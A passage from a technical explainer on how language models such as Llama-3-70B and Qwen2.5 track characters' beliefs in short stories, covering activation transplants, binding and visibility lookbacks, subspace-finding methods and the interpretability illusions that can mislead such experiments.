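The "beer" answer also leaves open which pointer the swap moved. Carla and the cup are second in the original story but first in the donor. If the last token still held their IDs at the layer of the swap, and not yet the ID of a drink, the swap would carry over (1, 1). The binding lookback would then match the address at "beer", and the answer would again be "beer". Determining whether the swap moved these IDs or the ID of a drink requires knowing when the binding lookback takes place, and swaps at the drinks themselves provide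 evidence on that.

### Swapping what the model stores at each drink

For these swaps, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story with the same characters, objects and drinks, but in the opposite order. Carla first fills the cup with coffee, and then Bob fills the bottle with beer. The answer to the question about Carla and the cup is "coffee" in both stories.

They replaced the vector at "beer" in the original run with the one at "beer" in the donor run, and did the same for "coffee". This keeps the words the same but changes any information the model has added about their place in the story. In the donor, beer belongs to the second character and the second object, so after the swap the address at "beer" is (2, 2) and the address at "coffee" is (1, 1). The question about Carla and the cup still gives the pointer (2, 2), which now leads to "beer". There the binding lookback finds the payload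 "drink 2". The ID for the second drink has also moved to "beer", so the answer lookback ends at the same word. The program therefore predicts "beer", again an answer that neither unedited run gives.

The model's answers match this prediction best at layers 33 to 38. The swap doesn't have this effect in the early layers because the vectors there contain little more than the word, which is the same in both runs. By layer 33, each drink's token also holds information about which character and object the drink goes with. Nobody in these stories has a false belief, so that information is equally a record of what the container actually holds.

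Prakash and colleagues take the result as evidence that the state tokens hold both the addresses and the payload. Under their own program, it's stronger evidence for the addresses, because swapping only the addresses, with each drink keeping its own ID, would give the same answer. The pointer (2, 2) would still lead to "beer", where the payload would now be "drink 1", and the first drink would still be beer. The main evidence for the payload is that, from layer 34, a swap at the last token can carry over "the first drink".

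The upper end of the range helps answer the question about the last token, but it also raises a difficulty. If the last token still held the IDs of Carla and the cup after layer 38, it would have to match them against the addresses at the drinks, so exchanging those addresses would still change the answer. The effect is weaker after layer 38, so the binding lookback has probably finished by then, and the "beer" answers from later swaps at the last token come from a new pointer, as the hypothesis requires.

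But the new pointer should also be sensitive to this swap. If the last token holds "drink 2" at layer 45, and the swap moves the ID for the second drink from "coffee" to "beer", the answer lookback should find "beer". So if the hypothesis is right as written, the swap should keep working until about layer 52. One possible explanation is that the answer lookback relies partly on something the swap leaves in place, such as the word's position in the text. Another is that the last token also holds a direct pointer to "coffee", like those Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. In either case, there would still be two steps, but the second would not rely on ordering IDs alone.

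### Why swapping the source needs frozen tokens

The hypothesis is that the addresses and the pointer are copies of IDs that originate at the names of the characters and objects in the story. To test this, Prakash and colleagues went back to the donor story with tea and water and copied its vectors at the characters and objects into the original run. After the swap, Carla and the cup have ID 1, and Bob and the bottle have ID 2.

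On its own, this swap should not change the model's answer, even if the hypothesis is right. The tokens for the drinks come later in the story than the names, so the model computes their addresses from the new IDs. The pointer from the question also uses the new IDs, so it still matches the address at "coffee".

To make the swap visible, the researchers had to keep one of the two copies from changing. They froze the state tokens, holding the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" to their values from the unedited run. The addresses then kept the old IDs while the pointer took the new ones.

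| Condition | Address at "beer" | Address at "coffee" | Pointer for Carla and the cup | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | coffee |
| Source swapped, state tokens recomputed | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | coffee |
| Source swapped, state tokens frozen | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | beer |

With the state tokens frozen, the swap produced the predicted answer, "beer", at layers 20 to 34. Without the freeze, it didn't reliably produce "beer" at any layer.

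The frozen version shows that the edit at the names affects the model. In the unfrozen version, the same edit leaves the answer at "coffee" because the addresses change along with the pointer. A researcher who had run only the unfrozen swap might have concluded that the names in the story carry nothing relevant, since an edit with no effect on the model would also leave the answer at "coffee".

Feng and Steinhardt had found the same kind of cancellation with people and countries. Swapping the labels on either the people or the countries reversed the model's answers, and swapping both restored them. They also froze the vectors at later words during their transplants, so that a change at one word couldn't spread to the others before the question.

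### Separate IDs for the character and the object

In all the examples with Carla and the cup, the character and the object have the same number, so a single ID for "the second event" would explain the results as well as separate IDs for the character and the object. To find out whether the model uses separate IDs, a researcher has to change one and leave the other alone.

Questions with the answer "unknown" make it possible to move a belief from one character to another. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains. The pointer is (2, 1), which matches no address. If an edit changes only the character's ID, the pointer becomes (1, 1), which matches the address at "beer". In effect, Carla acquires Bob's belief about the bottle, although the question still names Carla.

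Prakash and colleagues made this kind of swap at the character's name in the story while freezing the object's ID and everything stored at the state tokens. The answer changed from "unknown" to the predicted drink. To test the object's ID, they swapped the IDs of both characters and objects in the story but froze the ID of the character in the question, so that only the object's part of the pointer could change. The answer again changed from "unknown" to a drink.

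They then repeated the two tests at the names in the question, and changing the ID at either the character's name or the object's had the same result. This fills in a step that the coarse test left out, in which the IDs go from the names in the story to the same names in the question, and from there to the last token. It also counts against the single-ID explanation. If each event had only one ID, the character and the object couldn't have mismatched IDs, and changing either one couldn't repair the mismatch.

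### The order of the steps across layers

Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers, and the experiments place the steps between layer 20 and the upper fifties.

| Layers | Tokens swapped | What the swap moves | Answer in place of "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story, with state tokens frozen | Source IDs | beer |
| 33–38 | Both state tokens | Addresses and payload of the binding lookback | beer |
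| 34–52 | Last token | Pointer of the answer lookback | beer |
| From about 56 | Last token | The word itself | tea |

The sequence fits the hypothesis well. Swaps at the names in the story stop working at about the layer where swaps at the drinks start working, and the last token gets its new pointer almost immediately afterwards. The pointer then stays there for nearly 20 layers before the word arrives. If the model fetched the word in one step, there would be no such interval, because a swap at the last token would go straight from having no effect to giving the donor's answer.

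Each range shows the layers where information is in place and still in use, not exactly where the model computes it. The ranges also come from slightly different procedures. In the first version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues describe the source swap as replacing the vectors in every layer up to the one shown, while the swaps at the drinks and at the last token replace the vectors in one layer at a time. Small overlaps, such as the one between layers 33 and 34, therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

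The swaps alone also don't show that attention matches a pointer with an address, which is the central idea of a lookback. To test this, Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each attention head's query matrix reads from the small subspace where they had located the answer lookback's pointer. The heads that read from it most strongly are in the later layers, where the hypothesis predicts the answer lookback takes place. The heads' value matrices line up in a similar way with the subspace that holds the answer word. This evidence is correlational, since a head's matrix can line up with a subspace that the head rarely uses.

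An older result also makes the second step more plausible. Prakash and colleagues point out that several of them had already found a process much like the answer lookback when they studied how models track which object is in which box. In that study, too, the model first found a reference based on position and then used it to fetch the word. The stories about boxes have no characters with beliefs, so this step, at least, seems to be part of a general method for retrieving information from a text.

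## Moving whether a character saw an event

In the stories so far, no character has watched another. The CausalToM versions with visibility statements add two sentences to the end of the story, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." As before, Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla fills the cup with coffee. The correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee", and the answers to the other three possible questions stay the same. The second added sentence changes no answers, because the rules in the prompt already imply that Carla has no belief about a bottle she neither filled nor saw Bob fill.

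Both sentences come after the actions. Since the model processes text from left to right, its vector at "coffee" can't contain anything about who watched Carla pour it. The model has to combine the two pieces of information later, and Prakash and colleagues propose that it does so with a third lookback.

### The visibility lookback

The hypothesis is that the model forms a visibility ID, an internal marker that records whether one character can see another's actions, at the visibility sentence. One copy would stay at that sentence as an address, next to a payload with information about the observed character. Another copy would go to the question and answer tokens as a pointer.

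This would fill a gap in the program for stories without visibility statements. A question about Bob and the cup gives the pointer (1, 2), which matches no address. If the payload is the ID of the character Bob watched, the model can also look under (2, 2), the address at "coffee". In simplified form:

```
VISIBILITY SENTENCE
  address: visibility ID
  payload: ID of the observed character (a conjecture)

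QUESTION AND ANSWER TOKENS
  pointer: visibility ID

VISIBILITY LOOKBACK
  if pointer and address match, bring the payload forward

BINDING LOOKBACK
  search under the observed character's ID too
```

### Three transplants

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues give an example in *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, the slides for a conference talk. In the original story, Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. Asked what Karen believes the jar contains, the model answers "unknown". In the donor story, Carla fills a cup with tea, Bob fills a bottle with water, and Carla can observe Bob's actions. If a transplant carries over the fact that the first character can observe the second, the answer about Karen should change to "coffee".

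The donor story doesn't mention coffee, so the word must have come from Karen's own story. But coffee is also the jar's actual contents, so an edit that made the model report those contents regardless of what Karen believes would have the same result. A donor in which only Bob can observe Carla would distinguish the two explanations. Transplanting from that donor should let Max see Karen and leave the answer about Karen at "unknown".

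Prakash and colleagues made three versions of the swap in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Layers | Visibility sentence only | Question and answer tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | coffee | unknown | coffee |
| 24–31 | unknown | unknown | coffee |
| After 31 | unknown | coffee | coffee |

The example suggests why the first swap has no effect below layer 10. At the lowest layer, the swap amounts to typing "Carla can observe Bob's actions" into a story about Karen and Max, which gives the model no information about either of them. For the swap to work at layer 10, the vectors must by then hold something that doesn't depend on the names, such as "the first character can see the second". By layer 23, the upper end of the range, the later tokens seem to have already received the information they use from the sentence, or at least enough of it that changing the sentence no longer helps.

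The second swap is the weakest evidence of the three. The question and answer tokens include the last token of the prompt, and in stories without visibility statements, that token holds a pointer such as "the second drink" from about layer 34 on. Copying this pointer into Karen's story would produce "coffee" even if it carried no information about who can see whom. The swap starts to work only a few layers before that, so the pointer could explain the result at most of the layers where the swap works. The timing still fits the hypothesis, because the payload would arrive just before the binding lookback uses it.

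In the second swap, the choice of donor question also matters if the researcher copies the question tokens. It makes no difference when only the visibility sentence is swapped, because that sentence's vectors are the same whichever question follows. On the slides, the donor question is about Carla's own cup, and the answer is "tea". Question tokens copied from that run would refer to the first character and the first object, and should lead to "soda". For the expected answer to be "coffee", the donor question has to be about the bottle, which Carla knows about only from watching Bob. This fits the paper's description of the donor as a run in which the character becomes aware of the object's contents.

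Even with the right question, beyond about layer 56 the last token should hold the donor's finished answer, "water". Prakash and colleagues describe the combined swap's effect as stable from layer 10 onward. That could be true up to the final layer only if the two stories used the same drinks or the swap left out the last token.

### The gap between layers 24 and 31

For about eight layers, the swaps work only when made together. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the model having already made both copies of the visibility ID by layer 24, so that changing only one creates a mismatch.

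| Swap in layers 24–31 | Address | Pointer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cannot see | cannot see | unknown |
| Visibility sentence only | can see | cannot see | unknown |
| Question and answer tokens only | cannot see | can see | unknown |
| Both | can see | can see | coffee |

The address and pointer also match in the unedited run, where the answer is "unknown". So a match isn't enough to produce "coffee", and the payload stored at a "can observe" sentence must differ from the one at a "cannot observe" sentence. This weakens the evidence from swapping only the question and answer tokens, because the visibility sentence then keeps its original payload, which wouldn't produce "coffee" for Karen even if the model retrieved it.

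Swapping only the visibility sentence is more informative. The sentence then has both the address and the payload from the donor, but the model still answers "unknown". Something that reached the question and answer tokens before layer 24, possibly an old pointer, must be blocking the answer.

Because the combined swap works, the information can't be passing through some other token during these layers. If it were, replacing the visibility sentence and the question and answer tokens together would miss it, and this swap would fail too.

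But a gradual transfer with no pointer or address would also leave a gap. Suppose attention carries the visibility information to the question in eight equal portions, one per layer, and the model answers "coffee" only if at least seven come from a run in which the character can see. Halfway through, swapping the sentence changes only the four portions still to come, and swapping the question tokens changes only the four that have arrived. Neither swap alone reaches seven, but swapping both changes all eight. This is a version of the problem Heimersheim and Nanda describe, in which a model needs two components at once.

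The opposite swap, copying "cannot observe" into a story where Karen can see Max, would be a useful check. If the model needs matching information in both places, either swap alone should change its answer from "coffee" to "unknown" in layers 24 to 31. If it still answers "coffee", the model may simply keep its original answer when an edit is partial. The CausalToM pairs all go from "cannot" to "can", but Prakash and colleagues' BigToM swaps go in both directions. The opposite swap wouldn't distinguish matching from gradual transfer, since both predict that the model will stop answering "coffee".

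The combination of states could also be the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit push a model's activity outside its normal range, which can be harmless but can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Every vector in these swaps comes from a real run, but the swaps combine a visibility sentence processed through 25 layers as "can observe" with question tokens processed through 25 layers after "cannot observe". That combination never occurs in ordinary text. The model might answer "unknown" because of the conflict, in which case the answer would be little evidence of how it normally retrieves the information.

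Measuring attention from the question tokens to the visibility sentence during these swaps would be a better test. If the model matches a pointer with an address, that attention should fall sharply when only one of them changes. If the transfer is gradual, the attention could stay much the same. Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads with the subspaces for the answer lookback, but not for the visibility lookback. The gap in the swap results is therefore good evidence that the model depends on information in two places, but weaker evidence that it compares the two.

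### What the model retrieves

To find out what the payload contains, Prakash and colleagues used attention knockout, a method that prevents chosen tokens from attending to others. They blocked the second visibility sentence, which in the donor story about Carla and Bob is "Carla can observe Bob's actions", from attending to the sentence in which the second character acts, the first visibility sentence, or both. They first blocked access in every attention head of every layer, then restored it one layer at a time and measured the IIA of the transplant. If the second visibility sentence depends on information from a blocked sentence, the IIA should fall.

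The IIA fell in all three cases. Prakash and colleagues attribute the drop in the layers up to about 15 to the two characters' ordering IDs not reaching the visibility sentence, where the model needs them to relate the characters. This explanation is slightly awkward, since the transplant already works from layer 10. The IIA also stayed low after layer 15, especially when they blocked both sentences. They conclude that the payload depends on something else reaching the visibility sentence, and suggest that this is the observed character's ID, which the model later uses to find the drink.

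The knockout supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second, because it shows which sentences matter but not which information from them the model uses. If the visibility sentence already has both characters' IDs by layer 15, it's unclear why it would need one of them again. The ID of the bottle or the water would explain the later loss at least as well, since the blocked sentence about Bob's action also contains those.

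Prakash and colleagues speculate about what the payload contains, and stories with two characters can't settle the question. When Karen observes Max, he, his jar and his coffee are each the second of their kind. A payload with any of their IDs would lead to "coffee", as would a flag meaning "Karen knows about everything".

Adding a third character would rule out some of these possibilities. Suppose Karen can see Max but not Tim, and the question is about Tim's glass. The model should answer "unknown" if the payload identifies Max, but name whatever Tim poured if the payload is only a flag. Prakash and colleagues tried three-character stories on larger Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The models could answer the questions when the stories had no visibility statements, but none did so consistently when the statements were included, so the team had no reliable behaviour to test a transplant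 on. If the models looked up observed characters by their IDs, we might expect them to handle a third character, so their failure is a reason to suspect that the mechanism is narrower.

### Changing who saw what in the text

Rewriting the story is a simpler way to change what a character saw, and it requires no access to the model's internal activity. Steele and colleagues did this with their selective-visibility stories, in which Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. The model has to infer Carol's belief from what she saw, so it is a derived belief. If Carol instead sees Ben but not Anna, the model's answer about what color Carol thinks the cup is should change from blue to red.

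For comparison, they took stories with an asserted belief, which the text states outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), and added or changed a clause about what the character could see. This should not affect the answer. They tested 200 stories per model.

| Model | Derived belief changes | Asserted belief stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.5% | 100% |
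| Mistral-7B | 99.5% | 95% |

The derived beliefs failed to change in only one to three stories per model. A model couldn't score this high by repeating the last colour, because the painters appear in random order, but it could by finding the name after "sees" and giving the colour paired with it, without tracking what Carol believes. The figures for asserted beliefs are less informative because the basic story names one colour, and the model can pass by copying it unless the added clause supplies another.

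With a text edit, unlike a transplant, the model reaches all its internal states by reading an ordinary story, so the result can't come from an unnatural combination of states. The edit also tests the whole process from reading the sentence to giving the answer. It shows that the answer depends on whether the story says the character could see the event, and how reliably.

This result doesn't show how the model uses that information. Steele and colleagues interpret it as a visibility lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe, but they say they haven't traced it to a particular attention head or to matching queries and keys. The transplant would change the answers just as reliably if the model computed Carol's belief as soon as it read the visibility clause and stored the resulting colour there. Prakash and colleagues didn't use transplants to test the lookback in any of the three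 models in the table.

An activation edit can test such differences because it can separate things that always change together in text. Rewording the story cannot make the visibility sentence mean "can observe" while the question tokens carry the effects of "cannot observe", and that combination revealed the gap between layers 24 and 31. A text edit also cannot show that a sentence about Carla and Bob contains something that applies equally to Karen and Max. Steele and colleagues also needed activation edits to find that derived and asserted beliefs largely share a subspace, even though they depend on visibility differently.

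### When assertion and sight conflict

A story can also state a character's belief and then have someone repaint the object. Steele and colleagues used 80 such stories to see which source of information gpt-4o-mini would follow.

| What the story contains, in order | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief, then repainting that the character sees | New paint colour | 91.2% |
| Stated belief, then repainting that the character doesn't see | Stated colour | 83.8% |
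| Stated belief, repainting that the character sees, stated belief again | Stated colour | 100% |

All three results fit a rule that the character believes the latest information available to them, whether it comes from the narrator's statement or from what they saw. Repeating the last colour would give only the first and third results, and a rule that sight always overrides a stated belief would give only the first two.

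The unseen repainting is the only case in which the right answer isn't the last colour mentioned. The model also did worst there, giving a colour other than the stated one in about one story in six. The last colour mentioned may therefore still have influenced some answers.

Steele and colleagues treat these results as evidence about behaviour only. They couldn't edit the internal activity of gpt-4o-mini, and they haven't repeated the test on a Qwen model. They don't yet know whether, when the character sees the repainting, the model internally replaces the stated colour with the new one or keeps both and chooses between them when it reaches the question.

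## Narrowing a transplant to a few directions

In the middle layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the vector at "coffee" contains the word itself and, if Prakash and colleagues are right, the ordering ID of the drink and copies of the IDs of Carla and the cup. Swapping the whole vector moves all of these together, so the swaps at the drinks couldn't separate the addresses from the payload. To test one variable, a researcher has to replace only the part of the vector that carries it.

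### Replacing part of a vector

The usual assumption is that a variable occupies a subspace. Suppose the columns of a matrix U are a few perpendicular directions, each of length 1. The matrix P = UUᵀ then keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and drops everything else. The swap becomes

h_new = P h_donor + (I − P) h_original

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term inserts the donor's content in the subspace, and the second keeps the original's content everywhere else. If P = I, the formula gives the whole-vector swap.

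A case with two dimensions and one direction can be worked by hand. Let h_original = (2, 1), h_donor = (−3, 1) and the direction be u = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of each vector along u is its dot product with u:

original: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2  
donor: 0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = −1

The swap has to lower the amount along u by 3, so

h_new = (2, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4).

The direction perpendicular to u is (−0.8, 0.6). The original vector's component along it is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1, and the new vector's is −0.16 − 0.84 = −1. The swap left this component unchanged and transferred none of the donor's component, which is 3.

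The second entry of the result is −1.4, although it was 1 in both runs. A swap along a slanted direction can therefore create values that appeared in neither run.

### Two ways to find the directions

Prakash and colleagues use desiderata-based component masking, which chooses from a ready-made list of directions. They store the model's activity at one token and layer for 500 samples and apply singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the stored activity they account for. Each of these singular vectors gets one entry in a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the swap includes it. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

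loss = −(logit of the predicted answer) + λ × (sum of the mask entries).

A logit is the score the model gives a word before it turns scores into probabilities. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every direction included, which keeps the mask sparse. Prakash and colleagues train each mask on 80 pairs of stories and validate it on another 80. They make one pass through the training pairs in batches of four, for only 20 updates, and then round every entry to 0 or 1. The singular vectors with an entry of 1 become the columns of U. In the swaps at the last token, which gave "beer" at some layers and "tea" at later ones, swapping only the subspaces worked as well as swapping the whole vector.

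Distributed alignment search, which Steele and colleagues use, builds its directions from scratch. It starts with arbitrary directions, carries out the swap on the training pairs, and gradually turns the directions so that the edited model gives the predicted answer more often. The model's own weights stay fixed. Over N pairs, the usual loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(predicted answer in the edited run).

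The directions must stay perpendicular to each other and of length 1 (orthonormal), so the swap formula is the same as before. The researcher chooses how many directions to use in advance, and Steele and colleagues use eight.

Both methods assume that the variable lies in a flat subspace. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that researchers knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols that way.

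Masking also assumes that the variable lines up with the singular vectors. If the difference between "first drink" and "second drink" is spread across ten of them, the mask must either include all ten, along with any other information they carry, or miss part of the difference. Distributed alignment search can learn the exact direction of the difference, but that freedom makes overfitting easier. A mask over 500 directions involves 500 yes-or-no choices, while eight free directions in a vector with 4,096 entries, a common size for a model with 7 billion parameters, involve more than 32,000 adjustable numbers. Some settings of those numbers may suit the particular names and colours in the training stories. A mask can also overfit, since it has more entries than there are training pairs, but it has fewer ways to do so.

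### Directions that work but that the model doesn't use

Both methods select directions because swapping them produces the predicted answer, so a high score on the same measure is partly a product of the search. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, where the search can use any reversible transformation of the model's activity, including highly non-linear ones. They proved that, under five assumptions, such a search can match any network to any algorithm for the task with perfect IIA.

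The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different vectors at every layer, and every layer must have some vector that leads to each possible output. It must be possible to divide the network's units in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and the network must solve the task on ordinary inputs. Roughly, because each input produces its own vector, a complex enough transformation can identify the inputs behind a swap and supply a vector that leads to the algorithm's answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the transformation performs.

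Such transformations can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm with one internal variable, the order in which the names recur. With non-linear transformations, IIA reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. The largest Pythia model began to master the task only around training step 3,000, but its IIA was nearly perfect from the start of training.

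Belief studies restrict the search to linear subspaces, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In the same experiments, the IIA of linear maps tracked the model's real ability much more closely. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps may also learn some of the task themselves.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a linear subspace can mislead. Their example is a network that returns its input, x, by way of three hidden units:

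h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x  
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Swapping either of these units alone doesn't change the output.

The direction halfway between the two is (0.707, 0.707, 0). Swapping along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer. The swap switches on the dormant unit because the disconnected unit differs between the two runs, while h₃ still holds 1. A researcher who looked only at outputs would conclude that this direction carries x. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is partly artificial in a network this simple, because rotating the coordinates makes the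 misleading direction look like the real one.

In GPT-2 Small, the effect is harder to explain away. The experiment used the same kind of sentence about two names, with a direction trained to make the model prefer the wrong name. The score is the percentage by which an edit reduces the model's preference for the right name, so at 100% the model has no preference on average.

| What the edit copied | Inside the MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
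|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Transplanting the whole MLP vector slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but transplanting one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, which is expected if the direction mixed disconnected and dormant activity. In the residual stream, dropping the unreadable part made much less difference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to this illusion. This is reassuring for belief transplants, which edit the residual stream.

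Even there, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of a swap's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole swap. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the answer the opposite way.

In their two-dimensional example, the donor and original differ by (1, 0), and the score for the donor's answer rises with the sum of the two entries. Swapping the whole vector raises the score by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, while swapping only the perpendicular part lowers it by 0.207. The extra gain comes from shifting the second entry by 0.354, although the donor and original don't differ in that entry.

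Training tends to find such directions because its objective rewards a larger effect. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, distributed alignment search found one direction in the last vector before the output that moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire vector did. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess across fourteen models by changing only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the input's real effect instead of exceeding it. A stronger effect is therefore not evidence that a subspace isolates a belief more cleanly. The loss that Prakash and colleagues use also rewards an ever higher logit, though Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test masking. IIA can hide the problem because it measures whether the answer changed, not by how much.

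### Activity the model never produces

As with the visibility swaps, ordinary stories may never produce anything like the edited vector, with its −1.4 in the worked example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses a simple case to show why such vectors are hard to avoid. Suppose a model's normal vectors fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first entry from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both normal vectors, gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from the centre. With enough swaps, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the entries being swapped. In the paper's measurements, edits made by distributed alignment search on a language model were among those that left the normal range.

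Such an edit can produce the right answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, unless later layers ignore the difference. The paper constructs a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B and has one hidden unit that is inactive for every normal input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network answer A, as intended, but for one of the two B inputs the answer comes entirely from that unit. Moving the edited vector back into the normal range for A removes the effect.

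In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces A in some contexts and an unrelated third class, C, in others, including contexts that would never produce C without the edit. A set of test stories that left out those contexts would make the edit look safe.

One remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss for the distance between the edited vector and the average of normal vectors with the intended values. For a belief transplant, the normal vectors could come from ordinary stories in which the character holds the transplanted belief. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited vectors closer to normal without lowering IIA. On a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was above 99% with and without it. So a nearly perfect IIA doesn't show that the edited vectors are normal. The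 penalty lowers the risk that the transplant works through a hidden route but doesn't rule it out.

Steele and colleagues ran into this problem when transplanting beliefs. They copied a subspace from a story about a belief into a question that the model was already answering with the character's belief. This should have changed nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted some answers. They traced the failure to donor contexts that put the activity slightly outside its normal range. On Mistral-7B, the same control scored about as well with a random subspace, so they couldn't use it to tell whether the problem occurred there too.

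### Checks on a learned subspace

At a minimum, the subspace should be tested on pairs of stories that were not used to find it. Steele and colleagues score theirs on 72 to 96 held-out combinations of names, objects and colours. The result depends heavily on how much the held-out stories differ from the training stories. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did well on new sentences, even in models with random weights, but failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Steele and colleagues have only four colours, so their held-out stories must reuse the training colours. Leaving out whole sets of names or values would be a stricter test.

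Another check is to swap a random subspace of the same size, which shows whether replacing any eight directions would change the answer. Directions found by a search can easily beat this baseline. In a vector with 4,096 entries, eight random directions capture on average only 0.2% of the squared length of the difference between two runs, so swapping them will rarely change the answer. This check also doesn't control for the search itself. To do that, a researcher can run the same search with arbitrary labels or on a model with random weights, and see how high the score gets when there is nothing to find.

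A subspace that holds a belief should also work on a readout (a type of question or belief) that it wasn't trained on. Steele and colleagues measure this as

transfer = (effect on the new readout − random effect) ÷ (effect on its own readout − random effect).

In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on beliefs stated in the text transferred at 0.74 to beliefs the model must infer from what a character saw, and transfer in the other direction was 0.79. A subspace fitted to the wording of one kind of story probably wouldn't transfer this well. But a direction that only promotes the word "red" would transfer just as well, so transfer alone doesn't show that the subspace holds a belief.

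Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing a transplant of the subspace with one of the whole vector at the same place, to reveal effects that come from the search for the subspace. This comparison only works when the hypothesis predicts the donor's own answer. If the aim is to move one variable and leave another behind, transplanting the whole vector moves both, so it should give a different answer from transplanting the subspace.

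The remaining check is to remove the subspace from an unedited run, with no donor story:

h_new = (I − P) h_original

If the model relies on the subspace, removing it should make the answers that depend on it fail, while removing a random subspace of equal size should have little effect. Steele and colleagues report this pattern for the subspaces that select between belief and reality. They argue that this result rules out the possibility that the directions work only in a swap.

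Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network shows that the argument is too strong. With x = 1, removing the misleading direction changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Removing h₃, the unit that actually carries the input, also gives 0. The misleading direction passes the removal test because removing a direction is the same as swapping in values from a donor whose vector is zero in the subspace, so removal can also switch on dormant activity. Swapping only the readable part of the direction exposes the problem, because that part is h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the output doesn't change. This swap is harder to do in a language model's residual stream, where many later components read the same vector and each may be unaffected by a different part of it.

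## Testing whether a character's belief is stored apart from the facts

Unlike CausalToM, the colour stories can separate a belief from a fact. After "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a model that answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world must keep both colours available for the same cup and use the right one for each question.

Steele and colleagues describe two ways in which a model could do this. It might build the frame (Anna's belief or reality) into its code for the colour, so that blue as a belief and blue as a fact are different codes. Or it might use the same code for blue in both cases and rely on something else to determine which colour a question retrieves. Written as sums, in the manner of binding IDs:

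separate codes: believed blue = f_belief(blue), real red = f_reality(red)  
shared code: believed blue = f(blue) + g(belief), real red = f(red) + g(reality)

If the codes are separate and use different directions, changing a subspace that controls answers about Anna's belief should not change answers about the real cup. If the code is shared, a subspace trained on either question should change both answers. The model may still record the frame in g, but outside the directions that hold the colour.

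### One subspace for both colours

Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find eight directions that control how a model completes "Anna thinks the cup is". Swapping along these directions changes the answer from "blue" to "green" if green is the believed colour in the donor story. They then applied the same directions, with no further training, to "In fact the cup is", where the swap should carry over the donor's real colour. The swap worked almost as well as it had for the question about Anna, whereas directions specific to beliefs would have left the answer at "red". Directions trained on the question about reality also worked on beliefs.

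The table shows how often each model answered correctly without an edit, and how well the directions transferred between the frames in 96 held-out stories. As before, 1 means full transfer and 0 means no better than random directions.

| Model | Correct about the belief | Correct about reality | Transfer between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
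| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 98% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 99% | 0.92 |

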